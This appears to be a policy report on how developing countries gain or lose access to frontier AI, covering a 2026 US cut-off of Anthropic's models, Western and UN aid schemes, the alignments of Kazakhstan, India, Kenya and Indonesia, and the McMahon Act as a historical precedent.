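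A few months may be too short to judge the cut-off's effects. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration made its surveillance more transparent and added safeguards, but distrust lasted for years, and the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. Governments that start planning for another cut-off now might not change suppliers until their current contracts end.

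### A poor test of exclusion

In June 2026 nearly everyone lost the same models at once, whereas a developing state excluded from a superhuman advisor would watch other states use it. A bank in Lagos fell no further behind a bank in New York, since neither had Fable. The exception was Mythos, which selected American organisations had from 26 June while foreign ones did not. Most developing states had never had access to Mythos, so the main losers were foreign members of Glasswing, many of them in allied countries.

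The loss was also small. Fable had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a ministry to build much around it. Users could go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor, and they had Fable again on 1 July. Most governments need more than eighteen days to sign a contract, and longer still to join an organisation.

Governments signed WAICO's founding agreement barely five weeks after the order, but the timing does not show that the cut-off caused any of them to join. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and preparations were well advanced. The order may have helped a hesitant government decide, but no signatory appears to have cited it as a reason. India, which protested more than any other developing country, stayed in Pax Silica and out of WAICO.

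### How easily hosted access can end

The episode is much better evidence about hosted access itself. A government ended the use of a model around the world within hours and without warning, while people running downloaded models were unaffected. Neither Anthropic's wish to keep selling to foreigners nor an alliance with the United States protected customers abroad. Customers in the United States could sue or write to their representatives in Congress, but foreign governments had to ask Lutnick for favours over dinner.

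Rozenshtein judged that the US government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Foreign customers have some bargaining power as long as that industry needs their business, but poor countries have the least because they buy little.

Access to a superhuman advisor might be harder to restore, though this is an inference from one case. Anthropic could argue that other models, including a Chinese one, found the same software flaws. The owner of an advisor far ahead of all other models could not make that argument, and officials would have a stronger security reason to keep it from foreigners.

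## Western and United Nations offers of training, computing power and funds

Developing countries can also get AI as aid. Western governments, foundations and companies offer training, research grants and free use of models, and the United Nations wants to raise $3 billion for skills and computing power. The Western schemes mostly help people use existing AI, and aid cuts since 2024 have weakened some of them. The UN lets every government take part in discussions about AI, but it has raised little money and has no authority over the companies that build frontier models.

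### Five Western offers

| Offer | Who pays, and how much | What recipients get | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | US State Department and eight American companies, over $100 million promised | Credits for cloud services and models, training, local datasets | The department and the companies | Some credits only for aims such as better public services or democracy |
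| AI for Development, second phase (2024) | Britain and Canada, £63.6 million over five years | University laboratories, research grants, help with AI policy | A committee of one official from each donor | Canadian limits on researchers tied to certain foreign institutes |
| Global Gateway (2021) | EU, its member states and private investors, with a target of €300 billion by 2027 for all infrastructure | Loans, guarantees and some grants for power, cables and data networks | EU institutions, governments and development banks | EU principles on democracy, the environment and security |
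| Current AI (2025) | France, foundations and companies, $400 million at launch | Open datasets and software | Its own board | Work must serve the public interest |
| Microsoft's investment pledge (2024) | Microsoft, over $12 billion in 2024 and 2025 | Data centres, internet connections, digital training | Microsoft | Customers pay for the cloud services |

The two largest sums are the least like aid. Microsoft expects to earn its $12 billion back from customers, and it keeps control of the data centres. Global Gateway relies heavily on loans and private money, and its target covers ports and railways as well as AI projects. Through OpenAI for Countries, which it announced in May 2025, OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home and expected them to invest in Stargate, its own data-centre project, in return.

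Current AI is closer to a gift, since anyone can use the datasets and software it pays for. But at its launch in Paris, it had less than a sixth of the $2.5 billion its founders wanted over five years.

### An American partnership that faded

Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI on 23 September 2024 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The US Department of State planned to contribute $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds", according to its *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024). It also planned to spend $23 million on related AI work abroad, about half of it on democracy, human rights and justice.

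The companies' pledges are hard to add up because they cover different things. IBM promised up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028, and Nvidia promised $10 million a year in training. Only three companies' pledges consisted mainly of free use of their machines or models: Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits, OpenAI an initial $1 million in credits for its models, and Anthropic up to $1 million for government projects. Companies normally count such credits at the price a customer would pay, which is more than the service costs them to provide.

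The ministry with 10,000 officials in the earlier example would pay Anthropic $6,000 a month, so the company's whole pledge of a million dollars in credits would still cover about fourteen such ministries for a year. They would then have to start paying or stop using the service. They would also have no more protection than paying customers from an order like the one in June 2026.

Microsoft promised digital and AI training for five million people in the Global South, a thousand times as many as China's 5,000 training places. The totals are hard to compare, because training can mean a short online course or a funded place in a laboratory, and neither measures how much anyone learned.

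In a notice, the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI asked organisations to express interest by 31 January 2025, eleven days after Donald Trump took office. The US government soon began to dismantle USAID, its main aid agency, which was due to run part of the related work. The partnership appears never to have published a list of the projects it chose. Individual companies may have kept their promises, but the joint programme seems to have lapsed when the administration that created it left office. Trump's officials turned to export packages that customers pay for.

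### The British and Canadian programme

AI for Development (AI4D) has lasted better. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) started it in Africa in 2020 with Swedish money, and Britain joined for the second phase, from April 2024 to March 2029. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, is contributing £53 million of the £63.6 million total. It had paid out about £6.5 million by April 2025, according to the FCDO's first annual review of the programme, *AI for Development* (2025).

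Most of the money goes to researchers. The review lists twelve laboratories at public universities in eleven African countries, three centres that advise governments on AI policy, and networks working on food, health and gender. One project translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language, and another monitors air pollution around Johannesburg with sensors that cost about $100 each. Researchers with AI4D grants helped draft the national AI strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda.

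The review, led by the programme's own managers, gave the programme an A+, and much of its praise was for setting up projects. It counted 1,100 people who had benefited from the funded inventions during the year, which is a reasonable start for research but very few for a public service. All of them benefited through work begun in the first phase.

African researchers have a lot of freedom to choose what they study, but they do not control the budget. A committee of one senior official from the FCDO and one from IDRC approves plans and spending.

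For security reasons, Canada also bars its public research funders from supporting researchers affiliated with listed institutes in China, Russia and Iran. An Indonesian engineer with a second post at a listed Chinese university, for example, would have to choose between the post and the grant. In April 2025 IDRC was still working out how many Asian researchers the rule would affect. The rule applies to researchers, whereas the State Department, in its draft letter on Pax Silica, would have asked governments to leave a Chinese organisation.

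Computing power has been harder to fund than people. Many African researchers rely on donated cloud credits that can end at any time, according to the newsletter Dear Hueman. Dear Hueman also describes a new AI4D computing hub at the University of Cape Town. USAID had agreed to help pay for an AI4D computing project before the US government dismantled the agency. Canada's IDRC (2025) then announced after that year's G7 summit that it would use AI4D to help poorer countries get the tools and infrastructure they need.

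AI4D has so far continued through two changes of British government and deep aid cuts. *Statistics paint a bleak picture for the world's most marginalised* (2026), from Bond, the network of British aid charities, reports that British aid fell to £13.04 billion in 2025, or 0.43% of national income. The government plans to reduce it to 0.3% by 2027/28. Even so, AI4D opened an Asian research network in February 2026, and the FCDO has since announced another programme on AI for scientific discovery.

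British funding looks less secure over the next few years. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for technology in the FCDO's published aid plans, worth £70 million over three years, and could not tell whether it funds AI4D. The FCDO's new development policy, published in July 2026, does not list digital technology among its priorities, and British aid given directly to African countries has fallen by 56% since 2024/25. Vota mainly worries that ministries in countries such as Kenya and Ghana will plan around British support and discover the shortfall only when work is due to start.

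### From two resolutions to a panel and a dialogue

The United States and China once cooperated on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote. The American text stressed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and human rights. The Chinese text called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which fits China's complaints about American chip controls. Both urged help for developing countries, but neither was binding or committed anyone to pay for that help.

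In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, again by consensus, to create two permanent bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies and others. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), a report from the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund, records more than 2,600 applications for the Panel's 40 seats.

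The Panel could help small states that have nobody to test AI systems, because its assessments don't come from Washington, Beijing or a company. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) highlights the report's finding that AI governance is scattered across more than 40 types of instrument, and is mostly voluntary and controlled by companies. The Panel cannot make a company show it an unreleased model, so if a laboratory built a superhuman advisor in private, the Panel might know little about it beyond what was public.

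The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, more than four times WAICO's membership. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw wide agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit from AI. They also wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

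Turning such agreement into rules will be difficult. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard for members to agree on anything specific. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate, although governments may care about it more than any other use.

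In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries make their AI rules compatible to a minimum level by 2027. Chatham House thinks this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and a common way to report accidents. A Kenyan developer could then show regulators in several countries the same safety test instead of paying for a new one each time. Chatham House also says the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

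### The American position

The Trump administration let the 2025 resolution pass but opposes any move by the new bodies toward global governance of AI. It spoke against this at the UN Security Council in September 2025, a day before the Dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

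Kratsios is partly objecting to something the UN has not proposed. Officials describe the Dialogue as a way to complement existing initiatives, and nobody has given it the power to license or stop a model. But a body that starts with shared definitions may later write standards, and the United States has more to lose from outside standards than countries without AI companies do. His position also gives China an easy role as a supporter of the Dialogue and the Panel, since neither can constrain Chinese companies.

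### The fund that has no money yet

In September 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global AI fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" by helping every country gain a basic ability to use and adapt AI. Governments did not create the fund, but they asked Secretary-General António Guterres to report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity building, which he did in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

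The report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity and internet connections, hardly any experts and usually no national AI strategy. Tier 4 countries develop their own leading models. The report found that 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy in 2024. To leave tier 0, a country needs some computing power, data and skills, and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this because the returns are too low, so the report suggests using taxes, charity or aid to fund a small amount of local computing power, topped up with cloud services. Because others would host the cloud services, countries would risk being cut off from them.

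Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund in a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, a report in the Kenyan news outlet The Eastleigh Voice. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, told the Dialogue that governments should set up the fund, and also asked for technology transfer and national control over training data. No government appears to have announced a contribution by early December. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

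In the UN's own tracker, *Objective 5.9* marks the milestone on financing as completed, but the milestone was only to submit a report.

Past fundraising is not encouraging. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which started in 2023 and covers the UN's digital work well beyond AI, had commitments of $8.6 million by March 2026, less than 0.3% of Guterres's target. The donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation, but not the American or Chinese government. The fund is now seeking more money, partly to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel to the Dialogue.

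China is among more than 20 countries that have nominated training centres for a UN network on AI capacity building, The Eastleigh Voice reported. Nominating an existing centre costs a government little, and visiting officials will learn on the host country's systems.

### What the money would buy

A cluster of 1,000 advanced chips would be useful to a country or a group of universities. It could run about sixty copies of Kimi K3 at once, or adapt many smaller models to local languages. Renting it for a year would cost about $26 million at $3 per chip per hour, the price used in the earlier example of a ministry's bill. The table converts each sum into chips at that price, assuming donors spent all of it on renting them.

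| Sum | Chips it would rent for one year |
|---|---|
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund, all commitments ($8.6 million) | 330 |
| Amazon's cloud credits ($10 million) | 380 |
| AI4D, whole five-year budget (about $83 million) | 3,100 |
| Current AI at launch ($400 million) | 15,200 |
| Proposed global AI fund ($3 billion) | 114,000 |

AI4D's entire budget would therefore keep about 600 chips running for its five years, with nothing left for the researchers. The proposed fund's full $3 billion would rent slightly more chips for one year than the United States has agreed to let Qatar's national AI company import, though Qatar's will probably be newer. Shared equally among the 118 countries that in 2024 belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN, the fund would give each about $25 million, enough to rent a 1,000-chip cluster for just under a year.

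Training a leading model takes much more computing power. An Nvidia H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic normally used for training, though in practice it might manage 40% of that. A thousand of them would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls. A developer could instead use 32,000 chips for three months. Renting the chips would cost about $210 million either way.

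That is less than Current AI had at its launch and a small part of what Guterres wants, so a group of donors could in principle pay for a large training run. They would still need experienced engineers, good data and permission to use that many American chips, and the experiments before the final run could cost more than the run itself. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used far more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Money only partly explains why no donor has offered developing countries a frontier model of their own. The donors designed these schemes to spread the use of AI, and the UN report treats building frontier models as a distant stage for most countries.

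### Skills, but few decisions

These offers give most recipients training and access to AI that the supplier can withdraw. Some will learn to run and adapt open-weight models, which is more secure than relying on a supplier. AI4D goes a little further by helping governments write their own AI policies. A ministry with good advisers can choose suppliers more carefully and negotiate contracts that protect it against a cut-off. AI4D also funds a centre in Cape Town that aims to bring African priorities into international debates on AI safety.

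Unlike the donors, the UN offers every state a formally equal seat in discussions about AI. But the most important decisions about access happen elsewhere. Six days before 163 delegations met in Geneva to discuss, among other things, who should benefit from AI, Anthropic and the US government settled between themselves how Anthropic's models would return.

Countries could gain more influence by pooling their resources. Chatham House recommends "compute coalitions", in which states share machines and expertise to depend less on the United States and China, and it mentions a Brazilian plan for 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. A coalition that bought hosted access for thirty countries could also ask for notice before any cut-off, which no member could easily get alone, although someone else would still own the service.

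The difference between skills and rights would probably matter more with a superhuman advisor, though this is an inference, since the donors had present-day AI in mind. Officials trained on today's models might use the advisor well if its owners gave them access, but these programmes would not oblige the owners to do so. To reassure developing states, a Western government would have to promise them continued access or a vote on the rules, and it could do either without spending much on aid.

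## How Kazakhstan, India, Kenya and Indonesia have responded

The United States and China have both courted Kazakhstan, India, Kenya and Indonesia. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. India joined only Pax Silica, while Kenya and Indonesia joined only WAICO but kept buying American technology. The United States had put all four in the second tier of its Diffusion Rule, and all four lost access to Fable for the same eighteen days in June 2026. Their responses are a small but useful test of whether exclusion drives states towards a rival.

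### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister for AI, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Three weeks later Kazakhstan signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

Kazakhstan's government gave separate reasons for joining the American and Chinese initiatives. Its *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) links the American coalition with data centres and high-tech manufacturing. President Tokayev defended WAICO on grounds of fairness, telling the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, according to his office, Akorda. He also offered to host the organisation's first meeting, as Bland reported in *Tokayev Offers Astana to Host New Global AI Body's First Meeting* (2026). Both memberships also have an economic motive. Oil brings in about half of Kazakhstan's export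 earnings, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

American companies supply the most important hardware. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips. Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, plans a $10 billion data-centre site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town with large power stations. Madiyev says the site will have 100,000 chips, as many as Qatar's national AI company may import. He wants 186 megawatts of capacity running in 2027.

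Kazakhstan uses both American and Chinese AI. Kazakh developers built KazLLM, one of two leading Kazakh-language models, on open weights from the American company Meta. Alekeyev writes that another national model, AlemLLM, came out of a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, and that teachers use OpenAI's services under a national licence.

Chinese companies also have a large share of the business. During Tokayev's July visit to Shanghai, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Some involved Huawei, and some concerned the Ekibastuz site. American chips and Chinese partners could therefore end up at the same site, which might make American officials slower to approve the chips.

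Kazakhstan has a lot to offer in return. Besides uranium, it produces beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and a mining company there plans to make 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips, The Times of Central Asia reports. It also lies on a trade route from Central Asia to Europe that avoids Russia. Few of WAICO's African members have as much to offer both Washington and Beijing.

### Kazakhstan after the draft letter

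Kazakhstan did not respond publicly when Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose a side, and it kept working with both. Four days after the report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Eurasianet treats the agreement as a sign that Kazakhstan would not give in, but the academies had probably negotiated it before the letter leaked.

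In late August Paul Kapur, the US State Department's senior official for South and Central Asia, reportedly expressed concern in Astana about Kazakhstan's membership of two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), published by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for the region, relayed this account from a local news site. Kazakhstan's reply is not public. Soon afterwards Tokayev told Xinhua that AI should not become a tool of geopolitical pressure and that his approach to it was in line with China's.

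None of this seems to have hurt Kazakhstan yet. Birbayeva (2026), in *'Our Relationship With Kazakhstan Has Never Been Stronger,' US Consul General Says*, reported that on 17 September the American consul general in Almaty said the relationship had "never been stronger" and that American and Kazakh companies had reached agreements worth $17 billion in the past year. Consuls general tend to say such things, but President Trump had also invited Tokayev to the December G20 summit in Miami, and in October Firebird signed an initial agreement with Kazakh companies to build a data centre.

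Alekeyev thinks Kazakhstan manages this by giving the two powers different things. It offers the United States a platform for promoting American norms, such as the Washington Model, a set of voluntary safety rules that six American companies signed in September. For China, it is taking part in the new Chinese institution. He sees the draft letter as a sign that Kazakhstan now has less room to manoeuvre. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows the region, told Azattyq Asia that joining both had not been a mistake, but that Kazakhstan had probably not expected the United States to object. He added that American pressure could easily backfire.

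The United States could put more pressure on Kazakhstan by delaying export licences for chips than by expelling it from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. That was in 2024, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, so the delay was not a penalty for joining WAICO. But if the chips for Ekibastuz also need licences, as seems likely, American officials could delay the whole project without giving a formal warning.

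Neighbouring Uzbekistan wants the same freedom, although it has joined only WAICO. Ten days after the leak, Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models, while China offered much cheaper open ones. "And we would like to have access to both," he said, according to Eurasianet.

### India's choice of Pax Silica

ITIF, a Washington think tank, lists seven governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025, and India was not among them. India signed two months later, during the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), it signed at an AI summit because the State Department had always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than chips. When the American coalition started without it, India joined late instead of turning to China.

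The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. India used it to present itself as a moral voice for smaller countries that lack the resources to cope with AI, according to Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026). American officials promoted their country's technology, and a White House adviser told the audience that the United States wanted the world to use it at every level, from chips upwards.

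Companies announced more than $250 billion in AI deals in New Delhi, according to Ratna's opinion piece *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*. The deals included partnerships between India's Tata Group and two American companies, OpenAI and the chip designer AMD. India can attract such offers because it has a huge market and one of the world's largest populations of software developers. Its government has been slower to spend. It spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it allocated to AI for the year to March 2026, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World.

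India sent a mid-ranking delegation to the Shanghai conference in July but did not sign the WAICO agreement. India's World attributes this to poor relations with China and worries about Chinese influence over critical technologies. After a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers in 2020, India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. American pressure is a less likely explanation, because Reuters did not report the draft letter until a month after the signing.

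India has stayed out of WAICO, but its companies still use Chinese AI. Some start-ups develop a product on a leading American model and then switch to a Chinese open-weight one, which industry executives say can cut running costs to about a tenth. India has therefore lost little access to technology by staying out. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* argues that it did give up a place in discussions about AI governance and closer contact with other developing economies. India can't avoid the organisation entirely, because China plans to expand WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, and India belongs to both.

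Joining the American side did not protect India from American restrictions either. India had been in Pax Silica for almost four months when the Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models, and the restriction applied to India as it did to everyone else.

### Kenya

Kenya had worked with Western governments on AI safety before it signed the WAICO agreement. In November 2024 it became the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched. The network's members test models together, and a 2025 exercise tested how well their safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili. Such tests give Kenyan researchers skills and contacts but give Kenya no right to use the models. WAICO does not restrict its members' cooperation with others, so Kenya can continue this work.

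Kenya also buys from both sides. Huawei built the government's data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi, with Chinese finance. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria that would run on geothermal power. Geothermal plants supply nearly half of Kenya's electricity, and this steady, low-carbon power is among the best things the country can offer a data-centre company. Kenya can also offer Swahili data, an active developer community, and the influence that comes with hosting one of the UN's four main offices.

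Kenya's national AI strategy, published in March 2025, suggests why the country might want several partners. The government wants Kenya to lead the region in AI research and to have more computing power and data of its own. WAICO's training and introductions to suppliers would help with those goals, and Kenya would have wanted that help even without US restrictions. This is an inference from the strategy, which came out before China proposed WAICO.

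Debt is another possible reason. Kenya borrowed several billion dollars from China to build a railway from the port of Mombasa, and in 2025 it converted the remaining dollar loans into yuan to lower its interest payments. Needing favours from China would give Kenya a reason to attend Chinese ceremonies, but it is only a guess that the loans influenced its decision on WAICO.

Kenya's ties with China have drawn some American criticism. The United States made Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024, a status that helps a country buy American military equipment. In 2025 Jim Risch, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed reviewing that status, partly because of Kenya's closeness to China. WAICO did not yet exist, so it was not the cause. Others in Washington have recommended courting Kenya harder. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed Kenya, with India, Indonesia and Brazil, among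 a few countries where it said the United States should concentrate its support for American cloud services and models.

### Indonesia

Indonesia has followed a "free and active" foreign policy since 1948, which means staying out of great-power blocs while taking part in world affairs. Joining WAICO fits that policy. Indonesia also joined BRICS in January 2025 while applying to the OECD.

Indonesia has kept close technology ties with the United States. In 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion in cloud services and AI there over four years. That same year, two Indonesian companies, Indosat and GoTo, launched Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models, and built the first versions on open weights from Google and Meta. Chinese companies are also well established there. Alibaba has run data centres in Indonesia since 2018, and Tencent has promised to invest $500 million in the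 country by 2030.

Indonesia has a large market and nickel, a metal used in batteries and steel. It mines more than half of the world's supply, and Chinese companies control about three-quarters of its refining capacity. In July 2025 Indonesia promised the United States that it would remove restrictions on critical mineral exports and make it easier to transfer personal data to America. In return, President Trump set a 19% tariff on Indonesian goods instead of the 32% he had threatened. A year later Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement. Signing gave China support but, unlike the American deal, required almost no concessions from Indonesia.

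The American chip-licensing rule of November 2026 covers Indonesia because of the risk that chips will be diverted, not as a punishment over WAICO.

### India and the Gulf as alternative suppliers

States that want to depend less on Washington and Beijing have started to look to India and the Gulf. India's most successful offer so far is software for public services. The Philippines and Ethiopia have built national identity systems on an open-source platform developed in Bangalore. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, hoped that the New Delhi summit would lead to similar cooperation on AI between developing countries. India can teach other governments a lot about running cheap digital services for very large populations, but it has no frontier model to supply.

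The Gulf states have more money and more chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could provide customers in Asia and Africa with AI computing power based in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. An Emirati company, Inception, also helped develop Sherkala, Kazakhstan's other leading Kazakh-language model.

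But Gulf suppliers depend heavily on American technology. Inception built Sherkala on Meta's model weights, and the Qatar deal shows that the United States can demand checks on who uses the chips it exports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees such partnerships as a way to build American rules into the infrastructure. A Kenyan customer of an Emirati data centre could still lose access because of a decision in Washington.

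### How well exclusion explains the choices

| State | Joined | What it can offer | Cost of its choice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica and WAICO | Uranium, other minerals, power, a trade route | American complaints, but no visible penalty |
| India | Pax Silica | A huge market, software developers, diplomatic weight | No say in WAICO |
| Kenya | WAICO | Geothermal power, Swahili data, regional influence | None clearly due to WAICO |
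| Indonesia | WAICO | Nickel, a large market | None clearly due to WAICO |

American restrictions do not explain why these states chose differently, since all four faced much the same ones. India complained most about the June cut-off but stayed out of WAICO. Kazakhstan joined despite the prospect of 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan supports China’s global AI cooperation plan*, Tokayev had endorsed China's proposal in Beijing in September 2025, nine months before the cut-off. However, the restrictions were mild. None of the four has been shut out of leading AI for long while others kept it, so their choices can't show how a state would respond to such exclusion.

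Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University study, that what a country can do with AI limits which policies it can choose. They sort countries into four types based on their governments' priorities and their AI capability, which they measure by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions.

| Type | Examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
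| Rule-balancing | The Southeast Asian group ASEAN, which includes Indonesia | Safety and compliance, drawing on outside rules |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Control over technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies |

The types help explain what each government wants from a supplier. Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total, so training and basic computing power matter more to Kenya than to India. But the types do not predict who joins WAICO. Cai and Guan put Brazil, India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the same group, and only Brazil joined. In their study, prepared for the conference at which China launched WAICO, they expect the differences among developing countries to keep the Global South from becoming a third pole in AI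 governance. They think these countries are more likely to cooperate on particular problems, such as data in local languages or the price of computing power.

Regime type explains these responses no better. Kazakhstan is authoritarian, while the other three countries hold competitive elections, and two of those three joined WAICO. Authoritarian governments may still find the organisation's stress on sovereignty more attractive, but democratic ones have evidently found it acceptable.

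Existing ties with China are consistent with how three of the four countries responded. Kenya has Chinese railway loans, and Indonesia has Chinese-run nickel refineries. *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, finds that Central Asian states, which include Kazakhstan, depend on Russia and China in every layer of their technology. But China is also one of India's two largest trading partners, and India did not join the other three. Trade seems to matter less than whether a government sees China as a military threat.

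Bargaining best explains Kazakhstan's response. Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, traces the country's habit of balancing the great powers to its first years of independence. Kazakhstan now leans towards China to offset Russia, and towards Turkey, Europe, the United States and others to offset both. Such a state does not need to be excluded from one bloc before it joins another. The $15 billion and $17 billion in company agreements suggest that the approach pays, although they cover far more than AI and much of the money may never be spent.

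Bargaining is possible only because states give up almost nothing by joining WAICO. Kenya and Indonesia could sign without losing American technology or money. India's difficulty would have been political, since its government would have had to explain to voters why it was joining a Chinese organisation. The ease of signing and India's quarrel with China together explain all four countries' choices, without appealing to exclusion.

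Kazakhstan could still provide a better test if the United States made the licences for Ekibastuz depend on leaving WAICO. Kazakhstan would then have to decide for the first time how much its membership is worth. Sánchez doubts that it would side with Washington on every issue. But it has no other announced source for 100,000 advanced chips, and China is short of them itself.

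## Two precedents: nuclear technology and communications satellites

No supplier has yet denied a courted state leading AI for years while its neighbours kept using it, so evidence about lasting exclusion has to come from older technologies. Nuclear technology and communications satellites are good precedents because the United States had a long lead in both and had to decide how much to share, and with whom. It began by keeping nuclear technology secret and sharing ownership of satellites.

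### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain helped invent the atomic bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. For a while the British project was ahead of the American one. The two governments merged their work in 1943, and British scientists moved to American laboratories. In 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep cooperating after the war.

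Congress ended this with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act forbade the US Atomic Energy Commission to give any foreign government fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. It also stopped exchanges of information with other nations, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The act made no exception for allies. The Senate had not seen the 1943 agreement with Britain, and McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that if it had, there would have been no such act.

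The act took effect on 1 January 1947, and a week later a small group of British ministers secretly decided to develop atomic weapons. Preparations had started well before, so the timing is weak evidence that exclusion drove Britain to build its own bomb. British officials began contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, according to the historian Andrew Brown, and ministers approved a reactor for the purpose that December. In October 1946 two economic ministers objected that Britain could not afford a uranium plant costing £30–40 million over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overcame their objections by insisting on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it", according to a British Academy chronology.

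The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) also gives several motives for the decision, including fear of the Soviet Union, a wish for independence and hopes for industrial recovery. NATO did not yet exist, so Britain could not count on American bombs to protect it. The McMahon Act made a British bomb more urgent and more expensive, but Britain would probably have wanted one anyway.

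Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. A month later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb, putting Britain behind again. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the following year Congress changed the law and the two countries resumed cooperation. The secrecy had already failed against the Soviet Union, the country that worried Washington most. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had passed bomb designs to the Soviets, who held their first test in 1949.

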